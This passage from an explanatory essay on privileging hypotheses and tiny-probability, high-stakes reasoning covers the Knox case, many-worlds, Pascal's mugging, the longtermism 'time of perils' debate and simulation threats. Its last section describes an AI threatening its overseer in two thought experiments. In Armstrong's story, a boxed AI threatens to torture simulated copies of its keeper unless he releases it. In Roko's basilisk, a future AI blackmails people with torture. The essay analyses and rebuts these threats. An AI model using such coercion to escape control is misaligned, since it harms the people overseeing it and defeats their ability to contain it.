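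The prosecution had reasons, some of which pointed specifically to the couple. According to TheJournal.ie, prosecutors said that a kitchen knife from Sollecito's home matched Kercher's wounds and had her DNA on the blade and Knox's on the handle. They also relied on a trace of Sollecito's DNA on Kercher's bra clasp. *Debunking komponisto on Amanda Knox (long)* (Nelson, 2010) defends the case for guilt, citing blood spots that contained both women's DNA, footprints, and signs of a faked break-in. Other users disputed many of these claims.

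A faked break-in would have been a good reason to look at the people who lived in the house. Nelson argued that an outsider had no motive to fake one, while a roommate would want to divert suspicion. The Local's *'No proof beyond doubt' in Kercher case* (2015) reports that the judge in Guede's trial ruled that Guede could not have acted alone. That ruling on its own was a reason to look for accomplices, but not to think that Knox was one.

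Komponisto goes too far in saying that the police could reach Knox only through Guede. She lived with the victim, so it was reasonable to question her before anyone had analysed the DNA. Good physical evidence would also have counted against her even if the police had looked for it because she swivelled her hips, since the reason for a search doesn't change how likely the result is if the suspect is innocent.

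The quality of the search does affect how strongly its result supports a hypothesis. *The Amanda Knox Test* dismisses the DNA on the knife partly because there was so little of it. Nelson replied, correctly, that a small sample doesn't mutate until it looks like Kercher's, but contamination was a much more plausible explanation than mutation. Suppose a careless laboratory would produce such a trace for one innocent suspect in twenty. The likelihood ratio then can't exceed 20, even if the chance of a coincidental DNA match is one in a billion, and a 1% probability of guilt would rise to at most about 17%.

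A court-ordered review found that investigators had made serious errors in collecting the evidence and that the traces on both the knife and the clasp might have been contaminated. DW's *Italian court* (2015) summarizes the reasons Italy's highest criminal court later gave for the final acquittal. Investigators had left the clasp on the floor for 46 days and kept the knife in an ordinary cardboard box. The judges found no proof that Knox or Sollecito had been in the room where Kercher died, and said that media attention had led to "a spasmodic search for one or more guilty parties". At the time, the court upheld only Knox's sentence for falsely accusing Lumumba.

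The couple's acquittal doesn't by itself show that the police privileged a hypothesis, since a properly run investigation can also end in an acquittal. Giobbi's own description of his methods is better evidence that they did. Investigators had some reason to consider Knox, but they treated her manner as if it could establish her guilt.

### The dispute over many worlds

The other disputed case concerns physics, where nobody can consult a list of the possible answers. Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wave function, which can combine several possible outcomes of a measurement, although an observer sees only one of them. On one view, measurement collapses the wave function to a single outcome. On the many-worlds view, it never collapses, and every outcome occurs in its own branch of reality.

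Yudkowsky's essay came partly from a recorded conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. By Yudkowsky's account, Aaronson admitted that no concrete evidence favoured collapse but said that some might turn up later. Aaronson also pointed out that many-worlds had not explained the Born rule, the formula that gives the probability of each outcome. If every outcome occurs, it is unclear what it means for one to be more probable than another.

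Yudkowsky accused him of privileging the hypothesis. An open question about the Born rule is a reason to look for an explanation, but Yudkowsky thought there must be "a trillion better ways" to explain it than by adding collapse. He thought collapse would be unlike any other law of physics, since it would be discontinuous and act faster than light. He believed physicists took it seriously only because of a historical accident.

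Several readers accused Yudkowsky of the same error. One listed possibilities he had left out, including that the wave function is only a tool for calculating probabilities, that collapse approximates a small extra term in the equations, and that the wave function leaves out some of the physical facts. Evidence against collapse supports each of these as well as many-worlds.

Another reader thought Yudkowsky had privileged many-worlds over David Bohm's theory, in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion. Bohm's theory has its own explanation of the Born rule, but it requires distant particles to influence one another instantly, which other readers saw as a good reason to give it a lower prior probability.

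Part of the disagreement was about how to count the options. One reader argued that there are only two, one world or many, so it can't be irrational to consider one of them. Another compared it to choosing among "many worlds", "many worlds and an orang-utan", "many worlds and an apple tree" and so on, and described the single-world theory as "many worlds and a process that destroys all but one of them". A single world starts with half the probability on the first count, but is one of countless unnecessary additions on the second. This is another example of partition dependence, where the way the options are listed can determine the answer before anyone considers the physics.

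A complexity prior avoids simply counting options, but it doesn't settle this dispute. It penalizes long descriptions of the laws, not large numbers of worlds, so defenders of many-worlds can say their theory is shorter because it leaves out the rule for collapse. Critics reply that many-worlds makes no testable predictions until someone adds or derives the Born rule. Adding the rule would lengthen the description, but many-worlds would keep its advantage if philosophers such as David Wallace succeed in their attempts to derive it from principles of rational choice.

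Physicists' opinions give some reason to keep several options in view, because physicists are experts who have studied the subject, and a view that many of them hold is very different from a name picked at random. But their opinions are hard to measure. One reader of the essay noted that polls had found widely varying support for many-worlds, and suspected that the wording of the questions and local social pressure explained the variation. Physicists also learn from the same textbooks, so their opinions are not independent.

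The historical accident Yudkowsky describes might explain why physicists heard about collapse first. One reader doubted that it could explain why they still take collapse seriously. Europeans once thought they could sail west to Asia without meeting another continent, and they readily gave up the idea when they found one in the way.

Anyone who accuses someone else of privileging a hypothesis therefore has to say which rivals were neglected and why those rivals deserve comparable weight. In Largeville, the register of inhabitants is enough to do both. In the Knox case, people disagreed about whether a roommate was a natural suspect and whether Guede could have acted alone. Yudkowsky did not name any of his trillion better explanations of the Born rule, so although he may be right that they exist, his critics can reasonably question the number.

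## Can very high stakes stand in for evidence?

High stakes can make it sensible to act on a hypothesis that is almost certainly false, as the hospital does with its £5 blood test and drivers do when they wear seat belts. In those cases people know roughly how common the harm is. The decision is harder when someone describes an enormous harm or benefit, offers little or no evidence for it, and argues that its size is reason enough to act.

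The argument relies on expected value, which we calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome of a choice by its probability and adding up the results. If a house has a 1 in 3,000 chance of burning down this year and would cost £300,000 to rebuild, the expected loss is £100. An owner who goes by expected value would pay up to £100 to remove the risk, even though the house will almost certainly not burn down.

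A precaution that would prevent a harm is therefore worth taking if:

probability of the harm > cost of the precaution / size of the harm

A £5 precaution against a loss of £500,000 is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 1 in 100,000. If the loss would be £5 trillion, any probability above one in a trillion is enough. So higher stakes lower the probability needed to justify acting, but they don't make the loss more probable. If the Largeville murderer had killed fifty people instead of one, each inhabitant's prior probability of guilt would still be one in a million.

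Anyone telling a story can easily add more victims, and each addition lowers the probability at which a listener should act. With enough victims, it seems that the listener should act on even a ridiculous story.

### Pascal's wager and the many gods

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal gave the most famous argument of this kind in the seventeenth century. If there is any chance above zero that God exists and rewards believers with infinite happiness, then believing has infinite expected value, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity. Whatever a person gives up to believe is finite, so Pascal concluded that people should wager on God and try to believe.

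The usual reply is the many-gods objection, which says that other possible gods would punish the same belief. David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, imagines two gods, only one of whom exists, each of whom damns anyone who believes in the other. He also suggests a god who punishes all believers not named Carol. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, adds a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to Heaven. Each of these gods has a probability above zero, so by Pascal's reasoning each provides an infinite reason to do something different.

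Infinite rewards and punishments don't cancel out, because infinity minus infinity has no defined value, so the calculation cannot be used to choose between options. Differences in probability also stop affecting the result, since a 50% chance of an infinite reward has the same expected value as a one in a trillion chance of it. Arguments from finite stakes are harder to dismiss because they avoid both problems.

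### Pascal's mugging

In Yudkowsky's finite version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each raised to the power of the threes above it. 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still. Yudkowsky points out that multiplying it by a fraction written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1 still gives more or less 3↑↑↑↑3.

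Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay. He said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, and he presented the case as an unsolved puzzle about what was wrong with the calculation. His practical concern was an artificial intelligence that would follow the calculation literally, without a human's sense that the result was absurd.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents, or 100 livres, the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will do so. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, or 20,000 livres. Pascal replies that the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100, and doubts that the mugger even has that much.

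The mugger now claims magical powers to grant any number of happy days. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers at one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵), and the probability that he has them and will also keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, and the money in his wallet is worth only one to him, so he hands over the wallet.

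If Pascal makes a mistake, it is committing to a probability before he hears how much the mugger is promising. He lowers the probability as the mugger offers more livres, but when the offer is in happy days, he fixes the probability first and lets the mugger choose the number to multiply it by.

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post, argues that a firm policy of ignoring blackmail works against Yudkowsky's mugger, who makes a threat, but not against Bostrom's, who offers a trade. The policy works because people have no reason to threaten someone who never pays. It doesn't help against a mugger who would carry out the threat regardless, so it cannot show that refusing is safe.

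### Does the probability fall as fast as the stakes rise?

Pascal's reply about the 20,000 livres can be made general. Let N be the number of people a mugger threatens to kill. By Bayes' rule, the expected number of deaths from refusing is at most:

P(ability) × P(threat given ability) / P(threat) × N

P(ability) is the prior probability that a stranger could kill N people. P(threat given ability) is the chance that a stranger with that power would make this threat, and P(threat) is the chance that any given stranger would, including liars and jokers. The result is an upper limit because a mugger with the power might not use it, or might use it even after being paid.

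The middle part of the formula measures how much hearing the threat raises the probability that the mugger has the power. If half of the strangers with the power would make the threat, compared with one in 2,000 of all strangers, hearing it multiplies the probability by 1,000. This factor can't grow much with N, because a liar can say "3↑↑↑↑3" as easily as "three". The outcome therefore depends on whether P(ability) falls fast enough to offset the growth in N. The table shows three possibilities, using invented priors and the factor of 1,000.

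| P(ability) | Expected deaths if N is a million | If N is a trillion | If N is 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ / √N | 0.001 | 1 | 1 billion |
| 10⁻⁹ / N | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 10⁻⁹ / N² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻³⁶ |

The mugger can always win in the first row by naming a bigger number. Naming a bigger number doesn't help in the second row, and it makes the threat less worrying in the third.

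For ordinary threats and offers, we have good reasons to expect something like the lower rows. Few people have 20,000 livres in hand, and fewer have 20 million. Such a reason is harder to find for magic powers, and a complexity prior doesn't provide one. Suppose that describing a mugger who really has the powers takes 1,000 bits more than describing one who is lying. The honest mugger then starts out about 10³⁰¹ times less probable than the liar. This ratio stays the same as N grows, because both descriptions have to include N. And N can grow very fast with almost no increase in the length of its description. For example, 3↑↑4, which is 3 to the power of 3↑↑3, has about 3.6 trillion digits.

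Yudkowsky considered changing the prior so that it also penalizes hypotheses requiring a lot of computation. This would defeat the mugger's argument, but it would also favour the theory that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, which would take far less computing than real galaxies. A prior chosen only because it defeats the mugger's argument may give wrong answers to other questions.

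### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more principled reason for the probability to fall, in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that is cited in the encyclopedia article *Pascal's mugging*. Few people can be in a position to affect vast numbers of others. If one person decides the fate of N people, only one of those N + 1 people is the decider, so anyone with no special reason to think they are that person should give it a probability of about 1/N. This reduction is known as the leverage penalty. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* gives the chance that someone will have the power to affect 10ⁿ people as roughly 1 in 10ⁿ.

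The penalty puts the mugger in the second row of the table, where naming a larger number doesn't help him. By itself, it still leaves an expected loss of about one life, which is worth more than five dollars. Refusing is reasonable only because magic powers are also extremely improbable for other reasons. The penalty doesn't obviously apply to Bostrom's mugger, because he offers all the extra days to Pascal, and there is no large group of people in which Pascal would be exceptional. Someone could apply the penalty to days instead of people, but would have to explain why days are the right thing to count.

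In his 2013 essay *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky raised the more serious worry that the penalty would make people dismiss strong evidence. In his example, the mugger responds to disbelief by opening a fiery gap in the sky, and people in the next street scream at the sight. If the chance of hallucinating or being fooled by such a sight is one in a trillion, it provides at most 40 bits of evidence. But if the mugger claims power over 10³⁰ people, the leverage penalty means that reaching even odds takes about 100 bits. The probability that the mugger is telling the truth stays below 1 in 10¹⁸, so even after seeing the hole in the sky, the victim must remain almost certain that the mugger is lying.

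The decision is as strange as the belief. Multiplying 10⁻¹⁸ by 10³⁰ people gives up to a trillion expected deaths, so the victim should pay five dollars to someone who is almost certainly lying. The problem also arises without magic. If scientists found good evidence that a decision made today would affect 10³⁰ future people, applying the penalty would lead them to disbelieve it.

### Limiting the stakes or ignoring the risk

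Another solution is to limit how much any outcome can matter. Bostrom's Pascal accepts that 2,000 happy days are a thousand times as good as two, and so on without end. Someone with a bounded utility function rejects this. For them, the value added by each extra day or life shrinks towards zero as the total value approaches some maximum. The mugger then can't keep raising the expected value by promising more, because beyond a certain point a bigger promise is hardly any better.

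The drawback of a limit is near indifference to additional deaths once the toll is very large. Suppose the limit is the equivalent of a trillion deaths and is approached smoothly, so that the badness of N deaths, measured in trillions of deaths, is 1 − e^(−N / 1 trillion). The first few deaths count almost in full. But a disaster that kills 100 trillion people is worse than one that kills 10 trillion by the equivalent of only about 45 million deaths, although it kills 90 trillion more people. With a higher limit, the problem arises only at larger death tolls, but the mugger can make up for a lower probability by threatening a greater harm.

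People can also ignore any probability below some threshold. Thorstad lists three proposed thresholds: around 1 in 100,000 from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, one in a million from Émile Borel, and 5 in 10 quadrillion from the philosopher Bradley Monton. Monton's threshold would have let Bostrom's Pascal refuse the mugger, but only narrowly. Pascal's probability that the mugger has the powers and will keep his promise is below the threshold, but his probability for the powers alone is slightly above it.

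The Effective Altruism Forum's entry objects that any threshold is arbitrary, and that whether a risk falls below it depends on how the risk is described. A 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe per century is about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. Someone who ignores risks below one in a million would therefore take this risk seriously if it were stated per century but ignore it if it were stated per minute.

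None of these replies is generally accepted. Each is also about how to act on a probability, or how a prior should depend on the stakes, and doesn't settle what probability a particular story deserves.

### The time of perils

The same issue arises in the debate over longtermism, the view that influencing the far future should be a priority, largely because so many people could live in it. Many longtermists want to reduce existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its potential. Thorstad (2022) argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that believing these risks to be high tends to weaken the case for reducing them.

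In a simple model where the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity survives four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the average to five, a gain of one century. The gain is also one century at any other constant risk, because humanity would still face the same risk in every later century. The gain is much larger if humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon become very low. If the risk fell to 0.001% per century from the next century onwards, removing this century's 20% risk would gain about 20,000 centuries.

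Thorstad wrote that the time of perils hypothesis "is probably false". Richard Yetter Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replied that this is not enough to defeat the longtermist argument. On the figures above, a 1% chance of a time of perils and a 99% chance of constant risk give an expected gain of about 201 centuries instead of one. Chappell argues more generally that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, even if the other 99% goes to low-stakes models. To rule out high stakes, a critic has to show that the high-stakes scenario is "not just unlikely, but vanishingly so".

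Chappell allowed two exceptions. An opposite scenario with equally high stakes might cancel the first, and people may sincerely give a claim a vanishingly small probability, which is how he would dismiss Pascal's mugger. He also cited an argument by Toby Ord and colleagues that a tiny estimated risk may be much smaller than the chance that the estimate is wrong. If an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000. This is a good reason to distrust tiny numbers that rest on a single argument, but the 1 in 1,000 needs its own justification. If an argument for Mortimer's innocence turned out to be flawed, the probability of his guilt would still be only one in a million.

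### The naming game

On 26 December 2025 Thorstad responded in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, accusing Chappell and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog of the "nontrivial probability gambit". Someone using this gambit answers a complaint about lack of evidence by giving the disputed claim a modest-looking probability and then arguing from the size of the stakes. Bentham's Bulldog had written that if there is a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people, then lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ creates an expected 10²⁸ extra lives.

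Thorstad objects that anyone can play this "naming game". He imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and a dictator called Carol who tortures all living things for a very long time. The sensible answer is that both scenarios are implausible, and it would be silly to invent a benevolent Darryl instead. Thorstad would happily give the time of carols a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He thinks longtermists likewise have to argue that their scenarios are more plausible than the alternatives.

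A probability of 1% isn't a safe default, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive scenarios can't add up to more than 100%. If 100 of them get 1% each, nothing is left for any other possibility, and people can easily invent more than 100. Raising a hypothesis like Mortimer's guilt from one in a million to 1% takes about 13 bits of evidence.

The limit applies only to scenarios that exclude one another. A thousand people can each have a 1% chance of catching a cold this week. A broad claim, such as "extinction risk will eventually fall somehow", can also be far more probable than any detailed version of it. Thorstad was writing about a more demanding claim, under which:

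- existential risk is very high now, perhaps 10–20% this century
- it drops within a few centuries
- it drops by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000
- it stays that low, without exception, for a million or even a billion years.

By the conjunction rule, the whole combination is no more probable than its least probable part. Thorstad argued that the combination doesn't obviously deserve a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵, and that strong, detailed claims about the future should get a very low probability by default.

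A small default weight also distorts an estimate more than it seems to when the scenarios are extreme. One reader of the exchange gave the example of someone who doesn't know how gravity weakens with distance. The correct exponent is −2. If the person gives 93.3% to −2 and 3.3% each to −20 and −200, the average is about −9 instead of −2. The two extreme options account for most of that average, although nobody had any evidence for them.

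Thorstad added that each use of the gambit lowers the expected value further. Longtermists may need it for the time of perils, for the size of future populations, and for the moral view that tiny chances of vast benefits should guide our choices. If twelve independent assumptions each had a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 10⁻²⁴, which would reduce 10²⁸ expected lives to 10,000.

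The same concern applies to thresholds. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, observe that it isn't fanatical to wear a seat belt for a 500-mile drive, which carries about a one in a million risk of death. They think society's chance of affecting the far future is well above that. Thorstad answers that the probability of the best scenarios could fall below even Monton's threshold once we multiply together the probabilities of all the uncertain assumptions.

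### What Thorstad and Chappell disagree about

Chappell replied the same day, in a comment on Thorstad's post, that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, and his numbers were only illustrations for readers who shared something like his priors. He objected that Thorstad, in his 2022 paper, had treated "probably false" as enough to undermine longtermism, when the question should have been whether the probability was negligible. He called this the "best model fallacy", which means choosing the most credible model and calculating expected value from it alone.

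He didn't find the time of carols "remotely as credible" as the time of perils. Another commenter, David Mathers, argued that the time of carols is less likely because it is much more specific. He compared it to predicting that Mars will have a crate-stacking robot nicknamed Carol, rather than just cars. More importantly, people don't want to die and will probably keep trying to reduce the risk of disaster, whereas hardly anyone wants endless compulsory carols. Mathers suspected that the time of perils deserved more than a tiny probability, but he wasn't sure.

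Thorstad answered on 29 December that his academic readers already understood uncertainty. He had called the arguments for the time of perils "inconclusive" so that readers could judge for themselves how improbable it was, and he hadn't stated his own probability because he didn't think his arguments were enough to support one. Chappell replied that reasonable people can start from different priors, and that neither side may treat its own as the default and demand that the other supply all the evidence. He thought the researcher Carl Shulman had made a reasonable case that humanity would become stable if it survived the next few centuries.

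Chappell and Thorstad both accept the arithmetic. On the figures used earlier, a 1% probability of a time of perils makes reducing this century's risk about 200 times as valuable, while a probability of one in a trillion makes almost no difference. They disagree about which probability is nearer the truth, and that can't be settled by calculating expected value. Chappell is right that "probably false" doesn't settle the matter, and his main point doesn't depend on the figure being 1%. But anyone who uses his argument to choose a cause needs a figure, and Thorstad is right that the figure needs support. In an earlier post, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell leaned towards a 1% risk of existential catastrophe this century, while admitting that such numbers were "basically made-up".

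Accusing the other side of overconfidence doesn't settle the dispute either. Commenting on Chappell's post, a reader called tobycrisford argued that a 10% chance of a time of perils also implies extreme confidence, because the risk in each later century has to be minute. He withdrew the objection after finding a counterexample. If the risk in the Nth century is 1/N, starting with the second, the chance of surviving N centuries is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × (N − 1)/N, which equals 1/N. The expected number of centuries is then 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which grows without limit.

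The total grows very slowly, however. The first ten million centuries, or a billion years, add only about 17 centuries to it. So modest assumptions about risk can produce an infinite expected future, but nearly all of it lies extremely far away in time, unless each later century is worth much more than the present one.

Such examples make it hard to distinguish a mugging from a serious argument. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry says that work on existential risk is no more like a mugging than voting in an election is. But *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a philosophical dialogue modelled on Bostrom's, makes the two harder to tell apart. In it, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint, appealing not to magic but to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

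### When do opposite scenarios cancel out?

Chappell's first exception, the opposite scenario, is also the many-gods objection in finite form. Suppose that refusing the mugger leads to S deaths with probability p, while paying leads to T deaths with probability q, perhaps because some other being punishes people who give in to muggers. In expectation, paying saves:

p × S − q × T

Two opposing scenarios with equal stakes cancel out only if they are equally probable. If the stakes differ, the probabilities must differ by the inverse factor, so a scenario with ten times the stakes must be one tenth as probable. Imagining the second scenario therefore doesn't cancel the first, for the same reason that imagining the first didn't make it probable.

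When the stakes are vast, the difference between p and q will dominate the decision unless they cancel exactly, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007. If p is 10⁻²⁰, q is 99.9% of p, and 10⁴⁰ lives are at stake either way, the difference is still 10¹⁷ expected lives in favour of paying.

Sometimes there is good reason to think they cancel. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause a near-infinity of suffering somewhere, but it might just as well prevent it. Nothing connects those letters with one result more than the other, so it is reasonable to give them the same probability. The reader thought the same was true of the mugger, who might kill people because he was paid. Another reader answered that the mugger had said what he would do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third objected that a being from outside the universe might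 not behave like people, and that a mugger has an obvious motive to lie.

The mugger's words are at least some evidence, unlike the letters on a keyboard, so there is less reason to expect an exact balance. The mugger's motive to lie weakens that evidence but does not reverse it, since a liar's threat is no evidence of what another being would do if the victim paid.

A large possible benefit can be offset without an equally large possible harm. A commenter called TFD told Chappell that many moderate negative terms in a sum might outweigh one large positive term. Chappell agreed that his 1% establishes high stakes only before everything else is counted, and said that finite creatures need rules of thumb because they can't model every possibility.

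A rule of thumb doesn't help much with the mugger, though. Nobody can estimate a probability like 10⁻²⁰ to within a factor of ten. If p and q could each be ten times larger or smaller than they seem, we can't tell from the calculation whether paying would save 10¹⁷ lives or lose far more.

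## What must be true for a simulation threat to be real?

The mugger in Yudkowsky's story threatens to simulate and kill strangers. In a simulation threat, an agent instead simulates the person it is threatening and punishes the copy if that person disobeys. The two best-known examples appeared on LessWrong.

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument about a future superintelligent AI that acts on humanity's considered wishes. Such an AI would want people to create it as soon as possible. Roko suggested it might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about existential risks but gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, so the AI would be more likely to exist. According to LessWrong's entry on the argument, Roko thought the AI would particularly target people who had thought about this,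 because they would be better at predicting its behaviour. He concluded that nobody should build such an AI. In some retellings the AI punishes simulated copies, which would let it reach people who died before it existed.

Yudkowsky replied angrily, deleted the post and banned the topic from the forum for several years. The post had caused real anxiety there, according to *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, an article that compares Roko's argument with older religious ones. The ban made the argument famous as "Roko's basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and other websites took the ban as a sign that LessWrong's users believed it. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a 2015 post written after the ban had ended, reports that the users had promptly rejected the argument. Yudkowsky later explained that he had thought Roko's version was obviously wrong but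 worried that some variant might work, and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it.

In the other example, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI confined to a computer, or "box", that can only exchange text with its keeper, Dave. The AI says that unless Dave releases it, it will create several million conscious copies of him, each in the situation he was in five minutes ago. Every copy that refuses to let it out will suffer a thousand subjective years of torture. The AI then asks how sure Dave is that he is outside the box. Vice's *The Superintelligent AI Says You're Just a Daydream* describes the tactic as convincing the keeper that he is almost certainly a simulation.

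### Five claims

Both threats depend on the same five claims, but the two stories give them very different support.

| What must be true | In Roko's argument | In Armstrong's story |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exists | Someone will build a superintelligent AI with the goals Roko describes | Dave is already talking to it |
| It can simulate this person | It can recreate someone, perhaps long dead, from whatever records survive | It can recreate Dave from what he types |
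| It gains by making the threat | People who foresee the punishment donate more | Dave lets it out |
| It carries out the threat | It punishes people when it is too late for them to donate | It tortures the copies after Dave has refused |
| The victim can know what it wants | People can work this out without hearing from the AI | It tells him |

By the conjunction rule, the threat is no more probable than the least probable of these claims. There are serious reasons to think that people may build a superintelligent AI, but Roko's scenario also requires that AI to act on humanity's considered wishes and be willing to torture people. Yudkowsky objected that torture and blackmail go against ordinary human values, so an AI that used them would not be the kind Roko was describing. If he was right, the details of Roko's story make one another less likely, unlike the steps of the museum theft, which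 were consistent with each other.

It is also unclear whether Roko's AI would gain anything from the threat. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* quotes a commenter called Gerard, who said that threats of torture would produce "a bloodthirsty pitchfork-wielding mob" outside the offices of the AI's would-be builders, not more donations. Roko agreed and said he was on the side of the mob. If most people would react that way, the threat would delay the AI's creation.

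Recreating a particular person is harder than predicting roughly what they will do. An AI that knows Dave only through a text terminal could probably simulate somebody who types like him, but it has no obvious way to reproduce his memories or what he can see from his chair. Copies without these would not be in his situation, so he could tell that he wasn't one of them.

Some of the claims depend on one another, so multiplying their separate probabilities would give the wrong answer. For example, an agent can't gain from a threat unless its victims can know what it wants. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they can know this and a 2% chance that the agent gains. The probability that both claims are true is then 2%, because the second can't be true without the first. Multiplying the two would give 0.2%, a tenth of the correct figure.

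Other connections make the threat less likely to be real. An AI that can simulate Dave accurately can find out how he would respond to blackmail. If he would switch it off at once, threatening him would be a mistake, and a more accurate simulation would make that clearer to the AI.

### Has anyone located the agent?

Nobody has observed Roko's AI or received a demand from it. Roko came up with it by reasoning about what an AI might want, and everyone else knows of it from his description or a retelling. Many other agents might one day simulate people for other reasons, and we have no evidence that this one is more likely than the others. A person who takes it seriously because the story is vivid and the punishment is severe is privileging the hypothesis. This objection concerns the probability that such an agent exists and doesn't address what the agent would do if it existed.

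One LessWrong post, *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, tries to find evidence that the simulators exist. It considers a person wondering whether they must help create simulated people who will suffer unless they, too, help create such people. If the world is as it appears, perhaps one person in 10,000 ever wonders about this. If simulators have filled the universe with people wondering about it, nearly everyone does. So this thought is 10,000 times as probable if the simulators exist, which is about 13 bits of evidence.

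The post concedes that any hypothesis on which most people share the thinker's current thoughts would gain the same support. Someone looking for a lost umbrella could claim 13 bits of evidence for the hypothesis that simulators have filled the universe with people looking for umbrellas. But the thought came first and the hypothesis was tailored to it, like Dr. Bad's list of orbits. If simulators could equally well have chosen any of 10,000 thoughts to fill the universe with, the chance that they chose this one is 1 in 10,000, which cancels the 13 bits the hypothesis gained. In the discussion, the post's author also raised a different doubt. On either hypothesis, exactly one observer is the person doing the reasoning, and on some views of probability this means the thought is not evidence at all.

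### When the agent makes the threat openly

Dave is better informed than Roko's readers because he has a message from the agent. The message leaves him little doubt that the AI exists and wants to get out. It is much weaker evidence that the AI can copy him or would torture the copies, since an AI that couldn't or wouldn't might send the same message. If an AI with the ability would make this threat half the time, and an AI without it a quarter of the time, the likelihood ratio is only two.

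In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Elga (2004) removes this doubt by assumption. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a battlestation on the moon when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never sends false or misleading messages. The message says that the force has created a duplicate of him, in a replica of the battlestation, whose experiences are indistinguishable from his. The force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, and so should surrender. Elga admits that he is "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion.

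Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects the equal split, partly because he argues that it confuses uncertainty with risk, treating a question Dr. Evil knows nothing about as if it had known odds. But on either view, Dr. Evil has learned of the duplicate from a source he has every reason to trust. Elga calls it absurd to give equal probability to being a brain in a vat merely because the experience would be the same. Under his argument, someone who has received no message and only imagines that the Philosophy Defense Force may have copied him has no reason to surrender.

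### What the simulation argument supports

Many people already suspect that they live in a simulation, often because of an argument that Bostrom published in 2003. As Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, restates it, at least one of the following is true:

- humanity is very likely to go extinct before reaching a "posthuman" stage
- posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own evolutionary history
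- we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The reasoning is that if civilisations often survive long enough to run such simulations, and choose to run many, simulated people with experiences like ours will vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. Any one of us would then probably be simulated.

Bostrom relies on theories about the physical limits of computing and on what future technology could build. His argument therefore differs from the old worry about brains in vats, which needs only the possibility that we are being deceived. He gives a "substantial probability" to our being in a simulation but prefers not to state a number. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites an earlier paper by Bostrom for a figure of about 20% and reports that the philosopher David Chalmers suggests about 25%.

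Harris himself thinks the case is weaker. A civilisation that can't rule out being simulated has reason to fear running its own simulations. Those simulations might overload the computers it depends on, or lead whoever runs those computers to shut it down. Harris therefore expects posthuman civilisations to avoid the risk.

Even a 20% chance of living in a simulation would do little to make a simulation threat credible. That chance would make it more believable that somebody can simulate people like us, but nothing in Bostrom's argument concerns punishments or demands. He says only that it is "conceivable" that simulators reward people for their behaviour, perhaps according to familiar moral norms. He advises people who may be simulated to act much as they would otherwise, for example by brushing their teeth and being kind.

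Some simulators would want to keep the simulation secret, and so would not want to send its inhabitants threats. If they want to learn how an unsimulated civilisation develops, they need the inhabitants to behave as unsimulated people would. Bostrom reports an argument by the philosopher Preston Greene that if the inhabitants discovered they were simulated, the simulation might lose its value to such simulators, who might then end it.

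### Why carry out the threat?

Yudkowsky's main objection, from a 2014 Reddit comment that LessWrong's entry reproduces, applies even if an agent like Roko's eventually exists. By the time it exists, the people it would threaten will already have donated or not. Punishing them would use resources and could not change what they did. Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, judges an action by what it causes, so it gives the agent no reason to carry out the threat.

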